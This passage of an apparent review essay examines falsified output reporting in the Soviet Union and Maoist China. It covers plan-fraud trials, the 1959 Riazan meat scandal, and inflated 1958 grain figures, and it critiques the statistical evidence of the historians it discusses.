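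Newspapers chose which stories to print, so these stories do not give reliable national rates. A published complaint put officials under pressure to act, so the share of accused people who were penalized is probably too high. The figure for retaliation could be too high, because newspapers often took up cases in which the complainant had failed to get satisfaction locally, or too low, because they would not have heard from people whom managers had frightened into silence.

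Lampert argues that false reporting was rarely stopped because many people benefited from it. A manager who inflated output shared the bonus with staff and workers, so they had reason to side with the manager against anyone who complained. Local party leaders usually sided with the manager too, to protect the region's reputation and their own connections. The person complaining lived among these people, while the authorities who might help were often hundreds of miles away and overwhelmed with letters. In 1975 the Central Committee and the three biggest Moscow dailies received more than 7,000 letters on an average working day.

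### Did medium-sized rings hide best?

Although the records contain only frauds that were discovered, Harrison tries to infer from them which frauds were most likely to stay hidden. A manager, a buyer and a local official could confirm one another's false stories, which a manager acting alone had nobody to do. But each additional participant expected a share of the gains and might give the others away. Concealment should therefore have worked best in rings that included everyone whose cooperation was needed but were still small enough to hold together. If so, rings of this size should be scarce among the discovered cases.

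| Offenders in the case | Trials, 1946–47 (59) | Party investigations, 1943–62 (86) |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 37 | 39 |
| Three to five | 6 | 34 |
| Six or more | 5 | 14 |

Harrison compares these numbers with a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with many small values and a few very large ones. In a statistical test, neither set of cases fits the curve. He concludes that there are more small and large rings than expected and fewer medium-sized ones, and that the missing medium-sized rings escaped detection.

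The trial figures could also reflect how officials chose which trials to describe. Russian officials may have picked their largest and most complicated trials, while a larger share of the other republics' trials had just one or two defendants. Combining the two groups could create a gap in the middle even if neither group had one. Harrison tested the 30 Russian trials separately and found the same two clusters, which answers this objection well.

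A bigger problem is that Harrison's counts for the trials add up to 48, not 59. His other figures, including his total of 163 defendants, suggest that the missing eleven trials had three to five defendants, which would raise the number of trials in that group from 6 to 17. A log-normal curve with the average and spread he reports would put about 20 trials there, so most of the gap would disappear. For the party investigations, the same calculation gives about 28 cases with three to five offenders. Harrison counts 34, so the party files contain no shortage of medium-sized rings. (His party counts add up to 87, one too many, but this makes little difference.) The test may have rejected the curve partly because the number of people in a ring must be a whole number of at least one.

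Joint schemes on farms involved more than 12 people on average, and other frauds no more than about five, so combining the two could produce two clusters of ring sizes even if every ring ran the same risk of discovery. Prosecutors also chose whom to charge, so the number of defendants at a trial may leave out superiors who knew about the fraud. It is plausible that medium-sized rings were hardest to detect, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

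### Campaigns and normal times

For a few months after the war, the state treated plan fraud as a serious crime. The decree of July 1946 called it a "criminal, anti-state practice", and 160 trials followed between October 1946 and June 1947. From October to January alone, prosecutors charged 249 people and courts convicted 242. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. When a local court gave a suspended sentence or forced labour at the offender's usual workplace, the centre criticised the decision and appealed for a harsher sentence.

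The campaign was small as well as short. Russian courts heard at most about 40 cases a month in a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. Courts sentenced more than 5,000 people for bribery in 1947, and in 1948 they sent more than 300,000 to prison for six years or more for stealing state property. In June 1947 the Russian justice minister asked permission to stop sending monthly reports, saying that new cases had become insignificant and that none concerned an offence committed since the decree. His account may not mean that the trials had frightened managers into honesty, because he was reporting on the success of his own ministry's campaign and the party files contain another peak of plan fraud in 1952.

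Harrison used the trial summaries to estimate what made sentences longer. He used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant.

| Factor | Average sentence in a trial (50 trials) | Longest sentence in a trial (58 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| One more defendant | About 5 months longer | About 1 year longer |
| Twice the distance from Moscow | About 7 months longer | No clear effect |
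| Trial inside Russia | No clear effect | Nearly 2 years shorter |

Harrison takes the first result to mean that judges punished conspiracy as well as the fraud itself, and punished ringleaders most of all. He may be right, but trials with more defendants may instead have involved worse frauds. He tries to allow for this, but he knows the fraud's size as a share of the plan in only 10 trials and the loss in rubles in only 29.

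The other two results suggest that managers closer to the centre of power received lighter sentences, either because they had useful connections or because the regime valued them more. Being close to the centre overlapped with being in Russia, and with so few trials it is difficult to tell which mattered. If the trials described in Russia were its most serious ones, sentences there should have been longer than elsewhere, so this bias can't explain why they were shorter, though differences between the republics' courts might.

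In normal times, managers caught by party investigators had much less to fear. Four in five party cases ended in reassignment or a milder penalty, such as a reprimand. Even "removal from post" usually meant another job in the same ministry. In the remaining fifth, the ministry or the party withdrew its protection, and expulsion from the party ended a manager's career. Officials considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. Prosecutors sometimes dropped the charges because the manager had moved on or the party had already imposed a penalty. Yet the frauds in the party files were, on average, far more costly than those in the trials.

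Harrison found no relationship between the penalty in a party case and the size of the fraud, the type of fraud or the number of people involved. He describes punishment in normal times as light and random. But the files give the loss in rubles for only 46 of the 88 proven cases, so he could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Why leaders tolerated false reports

Experienced managers were hard to replace. Harrison argues that Stalin had learned this from the mass arrests and executions of the late 1930s. Managers also had to break rules to do their jobs, for instance by trading materials they were not supposed to have. When superiors discovered a violation, they often could not tell whether the manager had acted for the plan or for personal gain. If they punished too quickly, the party could lose a loyal and capable person.

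An honest investigation could also embarrass the people who had set the plan. If planners demand 100 tons from a factory that can make only 80, a prosecutor who proves that it made 80 also raises the question of why they demanded 100. The best remedy would be to lower the quota, but that would mean admitting a mistake. Forcing the factory to try for 100 by any means could do more damage than the lie. Harrison therefore suggests that when leaders could not correct a bad plan, a false report might be the second-best outcome "for everyone". "For everyone" is too generous, since families in Cheliabinsk got apartments without heating. Harrison also infers the motive from how officials behaved, and the same behaviour would make sense if they were only protecting themselves and their colleagues.

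The centre tolerated false reports only until they became too damaging or too public. It then returned to harsh punishment, as it did with a new decree in 1961 after the Riazan meat scandal.

### Did weak monitoring encourage lying?

Harrison argues that Soviet monitoring made managers more likely to lie. Inspectors and party officials constantly demanded information and showed managers that nobody trusted them, yet they seldom caught or seriously punished anyone. He cites experiments by Günther Schulze and Björn Frank in which monitoring deterred some dishonesty but also weakened people's own motivation to be honest. Soviet monitoring could have increased lying if it weakened that motivation but deterred little dishonesty. According to Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, people who cheat without being challenged come to believe that cheating does not matter.

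The argument that weak enforcement failed to deter managers is convincing. Jeffrey Grogger's research on crime, which Harrison cites, found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. The rewards were also large compared with the usual penalty. A director who falsely claimed a monthly bonus of 20 to 50 percent of salary for seven and a half months would collect between one and a half and nearly four months' pay, and if caught would most likely be reprimanded or transferred.

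It is much less certain that monitoring itself made managers dishonest. The experiments did not involve Soviet managers, and Harrison has no comparison group of similar managers who worked under the same quotas with less supervision. The bonus and the low risk of punishment would be enough to explain the lying, even if monitoring did not make managers less honest. If it did, fewer inspections might have helped, but if monitoring was just ineffective, the centre needed inspectors who could measure output themselves and did not answer to the region they inspected.

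## The Riazan meat campaign of 1959

In 1959 Moscow twice sent inspectors of this kind to Riazan, a farming region southeast of the capital, and both times stopped their work after the regional party secretary, Aleksei Larionov, objected. Riazan was leading a national campaign for meat, and that December it reported tripling its deliveries in one year, to 150,000 tons. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013), a study of the party archives, puts the region's true output at about 60,000 tons.

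### From 51,000 tons to 150,000

Nikita Khrushchev wanted Soviet citizens to eat as much meat per head as Americans by 1965. Harrison notes that this would have required national deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years. Khrushchev chose Riazan to lead the way partly because it had reported tripling its milk yields between 1953 and 1958. Its officials later admitted that many districts had falsified their milk figures.

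Riazan delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December 1958 the regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons as a "socialist obligation", a public promise to exceed the plan. Larionov phoned Khrushchev with the news. Within days Vladimir Mylarshchikov, an agricultural official whom Khrushchev trusted, arrived from Moscow and asked for 150,000 tons, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. Larionov announced the higher figure on 3 January. The historian Roy Medvedev writes that the editors of *Pravda* at first refused to publish such an unrealistic pledge and gave way only when Khrushchev intervened. The pledge appeared on the front page on 9 January.

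Riazan completed the first 51,000 tons almost two months late. On 1 October it was still 25,000 tons short of the second 51,000. It then reported 26,300 tons in ten days, about a third as much as in the previous nine months, and declared the "second plan" fulfilled on 13 October. A suspicious official at the Russian statistical administration sent two inspectors on 15 October, but Larionov demanded their recall and got it.

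The next day Khrushchev held a Kremlin reception for women farmworkers from Riazan. He told the region's leaders that if they found they would fall short, they should say so honestly and the Central Committee would not condemn them. Aristov, the Moscow official who oversaw the Russian regions, used this advice to blame Larionov in a speech, *Выступление заместителя председателя Бюро ЦК КПСС по РСФСР А.Б. Аристова на пленуме* (1961). But *Pravda* had printed the advice at the time, so Khrushchev did give it. Larionov had also promised Khrushchev in public that Riazan would keep its word whatever it took, and Khrushchev had replied that he believed him.

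### A promise from every district

By then Riazan did not have enough cattle for a third plan. Larionov called the district party secretaries to an emergency meeting in October, after preparing two of them, Kabanov and Ponomarev. He asked Kabanov in front of the others whether his district would fulfil the plan, and Kabanov said it would. Larionov then went through the other districts by name, and each secretary personally promised the same in front of the rest, making it harder for the next to refuse. One of them, Tsyplakov, recalled that nobody was asked how he would do it.

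A "meat commission" under Larionov's deputy Zenin enforced these promises. It phoned district secretaries at eleven at night to demand 600 tons by nine the next morning, and it took animals from private households as well as farms. When the region's chief accountant at the finance ministry raised the question of deception, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window.

### What the 150,000 tons consisted of

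Investigators from the party's bureau for Russia later worked out how Riazan had reached its figure.

| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Riazan's own farms and households | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted now for later delivery | 31,200 |
| Receipts without goods | 16,800 |

The parts add up to slightly less than 150,000 because the first is a round number. Gorlizki thinks the last is probably too low.

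Even the real 60,000 tons included meat taken from later years' production. Larionov's second secretary warned him that handing over young and underweight cattle would destroy the region's reserves, but Larionov answered that they had given their word.

Buyers from Riazan bought meat in neighbouring regions and even in Moscow shops. They spent 237 million rubles, or 6,000 rubles a ton. The purchases were legal and the meat existed, but they did not add to the country's food supply.

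A rule of August 1959 let farms weigh thin animals, count that weight toward the current year's plan and keep the animals to fatten for later delivery. Only the extra weight was supposed to count the following year. Some farms in Riazan exploited the rule by counting the whole animal in both years, and some of the cattle did not exist. Aristov said that Moscow had authorised 10,000 tons, on state farms only. Zenin claimed that Khrushchev had personally approved 31,200 tons. Each man had a reason to shift the blame, so it remains unclear how much Khrushchev knew.

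The receipts without goods depended on a different concession, which let a region leave half of its above-plan meat for local people. This allowance grew with the surplus the region reported. On paper, farms sold cattle to the state procurement agency, the agency sold them to village cooperatives, and the cooperatives sold them back to the farms, which could then "deliver" the same animals again. Aristov told the Riazan party committee that nobody in the villages had bought a single kilogram of this meat.

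### When every region does the same

Suppose ten regions each produce 60,000 tons of meat and pledge 100,000. One region can make up its shortfall by buying less than 5,000 tons from each of the others. If all ten try this, they need 400,000 tons more than they produce. They can outbid one another for the same meat or count it more than once, but the total remains 600,000 tons.

Something similar happened in 1959 and 1960 because other regions had followed Riazan's example. The party secretary of Kirov, a region northeast of Moscow, later complained that Kostroma and Tula had each aimed to fulfil three annual plans, and Gorky 2.6. Kometchikov's *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»* covers Tula's own scandal. Harrison describes a growing "carousel" in which meat circulated between provinces and officials counted it repeatedly. Shoppers eventually noticed that the reported meat was not in the shops.

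Riazan began 1960 with a smaller herd, and because it had booked future deliveries early, it owed the state cattle that it had already counted. Larionov nevertheless pledged 200,000 tons for the new year. In early summer he wrote to Zenin that he was worried about 20,000 tons still owed. According to Aristov, Riazan delivered a total of 168,000 tons in 1959 and the first eleven months of 1960, against pledges of 350,000 for the two years.

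The campaign left Riazan's collective farms in debt. By 1 October 1960 they owed 350.2 million rubles and had 2.6 million in the bank, according to the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Harrison quotes. The farms expected to earn 491 million rubles in 1960 but needed 1,040 million for expenses and debts. Many could not pay their members, who stopped coming to work.

Harrison argues that a false report can do less harm than a bad plan. That fits the 48,000 tons of meat that Riazan invented or counted early, since delivering them would have meant slaughtering even more of the herd. But it does not excuse the purchases, which put the farms into debt. Admitting the shortfall in October would have avoided the lies and much of the slaughter.

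### Fear, enthusiasm or trust

Historians have usually explained the fraud in one of two ways. Some argue that powerful leaders forced officials who were too weak to resist. The night-time phone calls support this, as does a story that circulated among Riazan's officials that the regional secretaries would hang from hooks in Larionov's ceiling if they failed. Others emphasize the ideological enthusiasm of the period. Khrushchev had just launched a Seven-Year Plan with near-utopian targets, and China was in the middle of its own campaign of impossible pledges. Officials may have reported the output their leaders hoped for.

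Gorlizki accepts that both played a part but thinks neither is enough. Issuing a receipt for nonexistent meat required the cooperation of farms, procurement agents, cooperatives, shops and accountants, any of whom could expose the others. He argues that officials would take that risk only if they could count on one another. He defines trust as a well-founded expectation that others will cooperate even when they might gain by defecting.

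Larionov had run Riazan since 1948 and had worked with many of his district secretaries for years. Of 18 secretaries he favoured in 1956, 15 were still in their posts in May 1960. He boasted that no party official under him had received a reprimand in five years. Members of his inner circle ran all five of the districts with the most receipts without goods. Sasovo, run by Kabanov, had the most, with 2,129 tons, about a fifth of all the meat it reported. When a statistical inspector found irregularities there, Kabanov told Larionov, who had the inspector dismissed.

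Such a circle could also deal with a complaint. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, a procurement official in Ponomarev's district, wrote to Khrushchev that farms and village shops had exchanged papers and money for meat that nobody could find. Ponomarev called a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a degenerate, and he helped collect more than 60 signatures denying the story. Evtiukhin backed down. Some of Larionov's supporters stayed loyal even when they had little left to gain. On 15 September 1960, two days after a call from Moscow to arrange his removal, seven party officials met secretly in a wood outside the city to plan an appeal on his behalf, but decided against it.

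### The comparison with Kirov

Gorlizki tests his explanation by comparing Riazan with Kirov, another farming region that supplied Moscow. Kirov's party secretary, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was obsessed with beating Riazan and was at least as much of a bully as Larionov. But he kept dismissing people. The region had 42 districts, and he replaced 40 district first secretaries in 1954 and 1955 and another 42 between 1956 and 1959.

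| Meat in 1959, tons | Riazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Bought | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Counted early as held-over cattle | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Receipts without goods | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

Riazan and Kirov bought similar amounts of meat, which was legal and fairly safe. Riazan counted ten times as much cattle early as Kirov did, and issued at least 16 times as much in receipts without goods, the most dangerous method. The gap between the regions was wider for riskier methods, as one would expect if trust mattered. Kirov's low figures are fairly believable. Pcheliakov's enemies were investigating false reports there before Moscow was, and the Central Committee received 5,281 complaints from the region in 1960. People there had good reason to report a large fraud if they knew of one.

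However, the same pattern could arise without any difference in trust. Excluding purchases and false entries, Kirov produced about 56,000 tons, close to Riazan's 60,000. Each region then bought nearly 40,000 more. This brought Kirov almost to its reported total, but Riazan still needed 50,000 tons to keep a promise that Khrushchev had publicised across the country. Having used up the safe methods, Riazan's officials could have turned to dangerous ones whether or not they trusted each other.

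Pcheliakov did pledge an extreme amount for 1960, first 130,000 tons and then 180,000. Receipts without goods still came to only 895 tons in the first half of that year, which is better evidence for Gorlizki. But Riazan had done much of its falsifying in the last three months of 1959, and investigators were already at work by the last three months of 1960, so Kirov's officials never had to close a gap of that size at the end of a year without scrutiny. Small-scale fraud was also common there, with cases in 19 of the region's 28 districts in 1960.

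It is also hard to tell whether trust led to the false figures or the false figures led to long careers, since Larionov had little reason to dismiss secretaries who kept bringing him good results. Comparing two regions can show that a harsh leader and a national meat campaign did not always lead to massive fraud, but not how much of the difference came from personal ties and how much from the size of the pledge or Khrushchev's protection. Gorlizki explains convincingly how Riazan organised and hid its fraud, but his account of why the fraud became so large is less convincing.

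### Exposure and punishment

By the summer of 1960 Larionov was drinking heavily and could no longer suppress the complaints. He killed himself on 22 September, just before Moscow could dismiss him. *Pravda* reported that he had died of an illness, and thousands of people attended the funeral. Gorlizki's archival date for the suicide is more reliable than Harrison's account, which could suggest a later date because it mentions the suicide after saying that the public scandal broke in January 1961. The September date also fits a scandal that party leaders handled in private for several months.

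The leadership then gave its own misleading account. On 2 and 3 December the party's bureau for Russia discussed the investigators' findings. Dmitrii Polianskii, a member of the Presidium (as the Politburo was then called), told the meeting that Riazan had supplied 60,000 tons and that there had been no second plan, let alone a third. But a week later Aristov told the Presidium that Riazan had fulfilled two plans, and in January he praised this to the Riazan party committee as a heroic feat. The state probably received about 102,000 tons, but Riazan had bought nearly 40,000 of them. The two-plan version protected Khrushchev, who had celebrated the second plan at the Kremlin.

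In Riazan the party expelled five leading officials, but prosecutors charged nobody. Aristov said the expelled men should be given work and could one day earn their way back into the party. In other regions, the investigations led to the largest purge of regional first secretaries since Stalin's death. Aristov lost his post after admitting that he had failed to act on warnings because he trusted Larionov.

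On 19 May 1961 the Central Committee sent party organisations a secret letter about the frauds. A Soviet official passed it to American intelligence, and it survives in English as the CIA's *CC/CPSU Letter and Accompanying Resolution Concerning the Eradication of Fraud* (1961). The letter describes similar cases across the country:

- Leaders in Tajikistan had added more than 121,000 tons of raw cotton to their reports over three years, and the yearly amount had almost doubled, from 28,700 tons to 55,600.
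- Omsk had counted some grain both as sold to the state and as seed for the spring, and then had to borrow seed.
- Three collective farms in western Ukraine had "sold" the same 250 imaginary cattle in a circle, so that each could add them to its herd.

The Tajik case gives Gorlizki some support because, according to the letter, the republic's leaders had promoted their relatives and friends. But its writers had an obvious interest in blaming local cliques instead of Moscow's targets. They also criticised party leaders who took reports "on trust". They complained that a district secretary in Moldavia who had forced officials to write receipts for missing meat was reprimanded and then given a larger district to run.

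A government decree of the same date ordered stricter control over reports of plan fulfilment, and in July the KGB adopted measures to carry it out, according to the archive entry for its *Order No. 0125 of the Chairman of the State Security Committee* (1961). A separate criminal decree, which the Russian reference entry *Приписки* dates to 24 May, made false reporting punishable by up to three years in prison. This was harsher than the usual reprimand but lighter than the ten-year maximum at the trials of 1946 and 1947.

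The decree threatened people who falsified reports but not those who demanded impossible results. Khrushchev went further in January 1961, telling the Central Committee that the real deception was taking on obligations that nobody could fulfil. His colleagues remembered his own part in raising Riazan's pledge, though he had not meant to include it. When they removed him in October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced him as party leader, told him he was to blame for the Riazan affair.

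## China's grain figures in 1958 and how they grew on the way up

The Chinese government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tons for 1958, about twice the 185 million it had announced for 1957. Its first official correction, in August 1959, lowered the total to 250 million. In 1979, statisticians put the real harvest at 200 million, though An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, suspect that even this figure is partly a guess.

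### How caution became dangerous

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years, using grain and labour from the countryside. Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, a senior economic planner, had argued for a slower pace. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao attacked both men at a series of party conferences in early 1958, until they publicly confessed to excessive caution. Ke Qingshi, a regional leader who supported Mao, joined the Politburo.

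Provincial leaders faced the same choice. In spring 1957, Henan's first party secretary, Pan Fusheng, issued a policy that rewarded farmers for higher output. That August the provincial governor, Wu Zhipu, denounced it as a programme for capitalism. Xu Ming's history of the Great Leap in Henan, *吳芝圃與河南大躍進運動* (1998), dates Wu's control of the province from this attack. Pan lost his post and Wu later took it. The two had been rivals since the early 1950s, so Pan's caution was probably not the only reason for his fall, but other officials could easily conclude that caution was dangerous.

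The national grain plan rose from 196 million tons in February 1958 to 216 million by March, according to Luo Pinghan (2006), in *Several Problems Concerning Grain Production and Sales in the Years from 1958 to 1962*. An earlier programme had set yield targets for 1967 of 400 jin per mu in the north, 500 in the middle of the country and 800 in the south. (One jin per mu is 7.5 kilograms per hectare.) Provinces now promised to reach these yields years early, although the real national average in 1958 was 210 jin per mu. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, find that from 1958 the central government gave most counties a yield target based on their location, and that all the targets look unrealistically high.

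### The competition in record yields

On 8 June 1958 the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, reported that a cooperative in Suiping county, Henan, had harvested 2,105 jin of wheat per mu, or 15.8 tons per hectare. (Fan and colleagues print 2,015, probably a slip.) *Comment les « spoutniks » sont montés au ciel* (Lu 2007) gives the previous world record as 1,497 jin, or 11.2 tons. Journalists and officials called such harvests "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and other counties soon reported their own.

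| Date, 1958 | Crop and place | Jin per mu | Tons per hectare | Multiple of the real national average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Wheat, Suiping, Henan | 2,105 | 15.8 | 18 |
| 12 June | Wheat, Suiping, Henan | 3,530 | 26.5 | 30 |
| 7 July | Wheat, Xiping, Henan | 7,320 | 54.9 | 62 |
| 22 September | Wheat, a state farm in Qinghai | 8,587 | 64.4 | 73 |
| 18 July | Rice, Minhou, Fujian | 5,806 | 43.5 | 17 |
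| 13 August | Rice, Macheng, Hubei | 36,957 | 277 | 108 |
| 5 September | Rice, Lian, Guangdong | 60,437 | 453 | 177 |
| 18 September | Rice, Huanjiang, Guangxi | 130,435 | 978 | 381 |

The last column uses Luo's 1958 averages of 118 jin per mu for wheat and 342 for rice. The Huanjiang claim equals almost 98 kilograms of rice per square metre.

In Huanjiang, villagers dug up nearly ripe rice from 18 mu and replanted it in a field of just over one mu. This yielded only about 13,000 jin. They reached the record figure of 130,000 jin by weighing the same grain repeatedly.

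Other places falsified their figures with less labour. In *躍進型統計體制的形成及其後果*, a study of Chinese statistics during the Great Leap, Zhao Shengzhong (2000) describes a county in Shandong that claimed 30,000 jin per mu by multiplying the number of plants by an assumed yield per plant. Officials in Pingjiang county, Hunan, swapped the results for 1957 and 1958 so that they could report the high 1957 yield for 1958.

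### From a field in Anhui to Beijing

Liang Zhiyuan was deputy head of the government office in Bo county, Anhui province. His memoir, *亳县农业“卫星”经验汇集官修记* (2003), traces one of these records from the field upward. On 27 September 1958, before anyone had cut the rice, the county's party congress announced that Wuma commune would harvest more than 50,000 jin of rice per mu. The party formed communes that autumn by merging cooperatives into units of several thousand households.

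The county party secretary took personal charge. Workers pulled the best plants from more than 100 mu of nearly ripe rice and packed them into a plot of 1.389 mu, where stakes and wire held them upright. They planted fresh grass along the edges to make the field look natural. The county reported its success to the prefecture and the province the same night and invited officials to visit. Many had their photographs taken standing on the ears of rice.

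The harvest came to 40,803 jin per mu, or about 56,700 jin from the plot. Rice in Bo actually yielded a little over 300 jin per mu, so even all the rice from 100 mu would have weighed only 30,000 to 40,000 jin. Unless those paddies were far better than average, someone must also have added to the weight. The province and the prefecture sent congratulatory telegrams, and in 1959 the State Council, China's cabinet, gave the county an award.

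Lower officials copied the method. When they ran out of time to transplant, they piled up the crop from many mu and reported it as the harvest of a few. The county received too many such claims to check, so it left some for the communes to verify and ignored others. It then chose 90 for a book of model harvests, listing the area and weight of each to several decimal places. Liang, one of the reviewers, had just lived through a campaign against "rightists" and approved every number without question.

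A record yield from a plot of 1.389 mu added almost nothing to a county's total, but it made a false total look modest by comparison. Bo County reported an average grain yield of 513 jin per mu for 1958, more than double the 1957 yield, and Liang says the county had already cut this figure several times. Anhui province then reported 22.5 million tons of grain to Beijing, although its real output was 8.9 million.

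### Pressure on the way down

Officials at each level demanded more than their own superiors had asked of them, or at least as much as their neighbours promised. Lu shows this in the southwestern province of Yunnan. In June 1958 the province ordered its counties to launch sputniks and to "pull out white flags". A white flag was Mao's term for backward, conservative thinking, and pulling one out could mean anything from criticism to dismissal. After the province dismissed the leaders of one county in Dali prefecture, the prefecture summoned all its county secretaries, who signed contracts to compete with one another. It then ranked the counties with red, blue and white flags. In August a neighbouring prefecture told its counties to learn from a county that claimed 100,000 jin of maize per mu.

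Someone at the lowest level had to accept the resulting demand. One township in Hubei called 150 cooperative leaders to a meeting and asked for a volunteer to grow a single sweet potato weighing 10,000 jin, or five tons. Nobody dared to object or to volunteer. The meeting ran without food or rest from six in the morning until five the next morning, when a man named Zhang gave in. The township got its promise by exhausting the leaders, whereas Larionov in Riazan had called on each secretary by name. Zhang planned to drain the village reservoir and assign 100 people to the sweet potato, but his father and uncles talked him out of it. Lu found few cases in which villagers stopped such a project.

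Officials who reported honestly risked arrest. In Linzhang county, Hebei, officials who gave true yields angered their superiors, and police arrested all the village officials in four villages in one night. In Zhenyuan county, Gansu, the county head and his deputy reported a serious grain shortage. The authorities declared them leaders of a counter-revolutionary group and arrested 1,503 people, of whom 333 died in prison. From July to September they also removed more than 870 cooperative officials there as "white flags". Zhao points out that these officials had collected most of the original farm data, so the purge also made it harder for the county to get accurate figures later.

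This pressure may explain why Chinese claims were so much more exaggerated than those of Soviet factory directors. A Soviet director needed only to pass a fixed threshold, while a Chinese county secretary had to keep up with other counties whose claims rose every week. The ratchet effect operated in China too. In April 1959 the government set that year's grain plan at 525 million tons, 40 percent above the false result for 1958 and 2.6 times the real one. (An and colleagues give the same number as a forecast for 1958.) But a secretary who might lose his post this month probably cared less about next year's quota.

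### How small additions multiply

Suppose a district grows 100 tons of grain and five levels of officials each add 20 percent to the figure they receive. The brigade reports 120 tons, the commune 144, the county 173, the prefecture 207 and the province 249. The final figure is about 2.5 times the true one.

The provincial figures that Fan and colleagues collected show errors of this size. They cover 22 provinces, every one of which reported too much.

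| Province | Reported output, 1958 (million tons) | Real output (million tons) | Over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5% |
| Hebei | 22.5 | 8.4 | 168.6% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154.2% |
| Hubei | 22.5 | 9.9 | 128.0% |
| Jiangsu | 22.5 | 11.1 | 102.7% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83.3% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |

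Together the 22 provinces reported 417 million tons but produced 186 million. Four provinces with different harvests all reported exactly 22.5 million tons, which is 45 billion jin. Sichuan and Hunan both reported exactly twice that, and Shandong reported a round 100 billion jin. Totals added up from thousands of farms would be unlikely to match like this. Provincial leaders seem more likely to have chosen figures that matched their neighbours' or sounded impressive, though rounding could explain some of the matches.

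Party documents show that by November 1958 provincial governments were cutting the figures they received from prefectures and counties, usually by 10 to 30 percent. If the provinces' total was 425 million tons after these cuts, the lower levels must have reported between about 470 and 610 million. Officials at or below the county level therefore added much of the exaggeration, in response to demands that had grown as they were passed down.

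### The statistical offices

China had copied its statistical system from the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. Local statistical offices answered to the office above them, which gave them some independence from local leaders. Zhao mentions a county party committee in Hebei that asked its statisticians for a survey of villagers' class background. They refused, and the committee had to get the data from the police.

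That independence ended in 1958. In March Mao criticised statisticians for clinging to Soviet rules that dampened popular enthusiasm. The State Statistical Bureau then told local offices to spend 90 percent of their time on local tasks and to get the party committee's approval before sending any figures upward. It also let them adapt their methods to local needs. The bureau had no field offices of its own, so it could not independently check the figures the provinces sent.

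In August, five or six provincial directors complained to Xue Muqiao, the head of the bureau, that their party committees had ordered them to submit false accounts and would punish them if they refused. Xue advised provincial directors to report whatever agricultural figures would please their leaders, but to keep the genuine ones in case the centre asked for them later. This advice protected the directors and could have preserved some accurate data, but it left the centre with false figures unless someone there was suspicious enough to ask for the genuine ones.

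Both stories come from Xue's memoirs, and he had reason to present himself as doing his best under pressure. In public he had encouraged the change. In June he told statisticians that they worked for other people and should ask those people how to calculate, and in October he told the provinces to invent their own flexible methods.

### Why discounting failed

The central government knew that some of the reports were false. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, and his colleague Liao Luyan sent the party leadership an estimate that allowed for exaggeration. The provinces had already reduced their own figures, to a total of 425 million tons, which the two men called fairly reliable. They wrote that the harvest would be at least 375 million tons even in the worst case, and that the government could safely publish that figure, which it did in December.

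They had cut the reported total by 12 percent when it needed a cut of 53 percent. One reason was that they adjusted the reports instead of measuring the harvest. They also believed that some farms were hiding grain, so they expected underreporting to offset some of the exaggeration. Soviet officials had made a similar assumption in Siberia in 1933. A much larger cut would also have meant questioning the Great Leap. That same month Mao told officials to be honest about figures, but he also called it "opportunism" to disbelieve the false ones entirely.

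A larger discount would not have solved the problem, because provinces had exaggerated by such different amounts. Reducing all 22 provinces' figures by 55 percent would have given roughly the right total, but it would have put Shandong at 22 million tons, almost twice its real harvest, and Jilin at 2.7 million, about half. A uniform discount penalizes the provinces that reported most honestly, and once officials expect one, they have a reason to exaggerate more to offset it.

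Some evidence did not depend on the harvest reports. In early October the food ministry told the leadership that the state had bought 2.45 million tons less grain since July than in the same months of 1957, and that stocks had fallen in 17 provinces. Slow harvesting could have explained these figures, since farms had sent many of their workers to make steel, but the figures still fitted badly with a harvest that had supposedly doubled.

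### Telling the superior what he believes

In 1993 the economist Canice Prendergast published a model of why subordinates become "yes men". A superior who cannot measure a subordinate's work directly judges it partly by whether the report agrees with his own opinion, so the subordinate shifts the report toward the superior's opinion. Fan and colleagues think this model describes China's officials well.

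In an invented example, a leader expects a harvest of 400 million tons, and an official who knows that it is 200 million reports 300 million, halfway between. If the leader knows that the official went halfway, he can work back to 200 million. In practice he is unsure how far each official went, so he loses some information, but in Prendergast's model a rational superior allows for the distortion and does not err consistently in one direction. If the leader instead thinks that the official moved only a tenth of the way toward his opinion, he will correct the 300 million only to 289 million and believe that he has been sceptical enough.

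Tan's estimate resembles this last case. Fan and colleagues suggest that Mao allowed too little for exaggeration because he wanted the Great Leap to succeed, and that theories of reporting should include such wishful thinking. This is plausible for the national total, but it rests on an inference about what Mao believed. The model explains the record yields less well. A subordinate who wants to agree with his superior should not report more than the superior expects, and there is no sign that anyone in Beijing expected 130,000 jin of rice per mu before Huanjiang claimed it. Competition between counties and the fear of a white flag explain those claims better.

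## The famine of 1959 to 1961 and who knew the figures were false

Chinese leaders planned for 1959 as if the 1958 grain harvest had been almost twice its real size of about 200 million tons. Real output fell by 15 percent in 1959 and by about as much again in 1960. At least 16.5 million people died in the famine that followed, most of them in the countryside.

### How false figures became decisions

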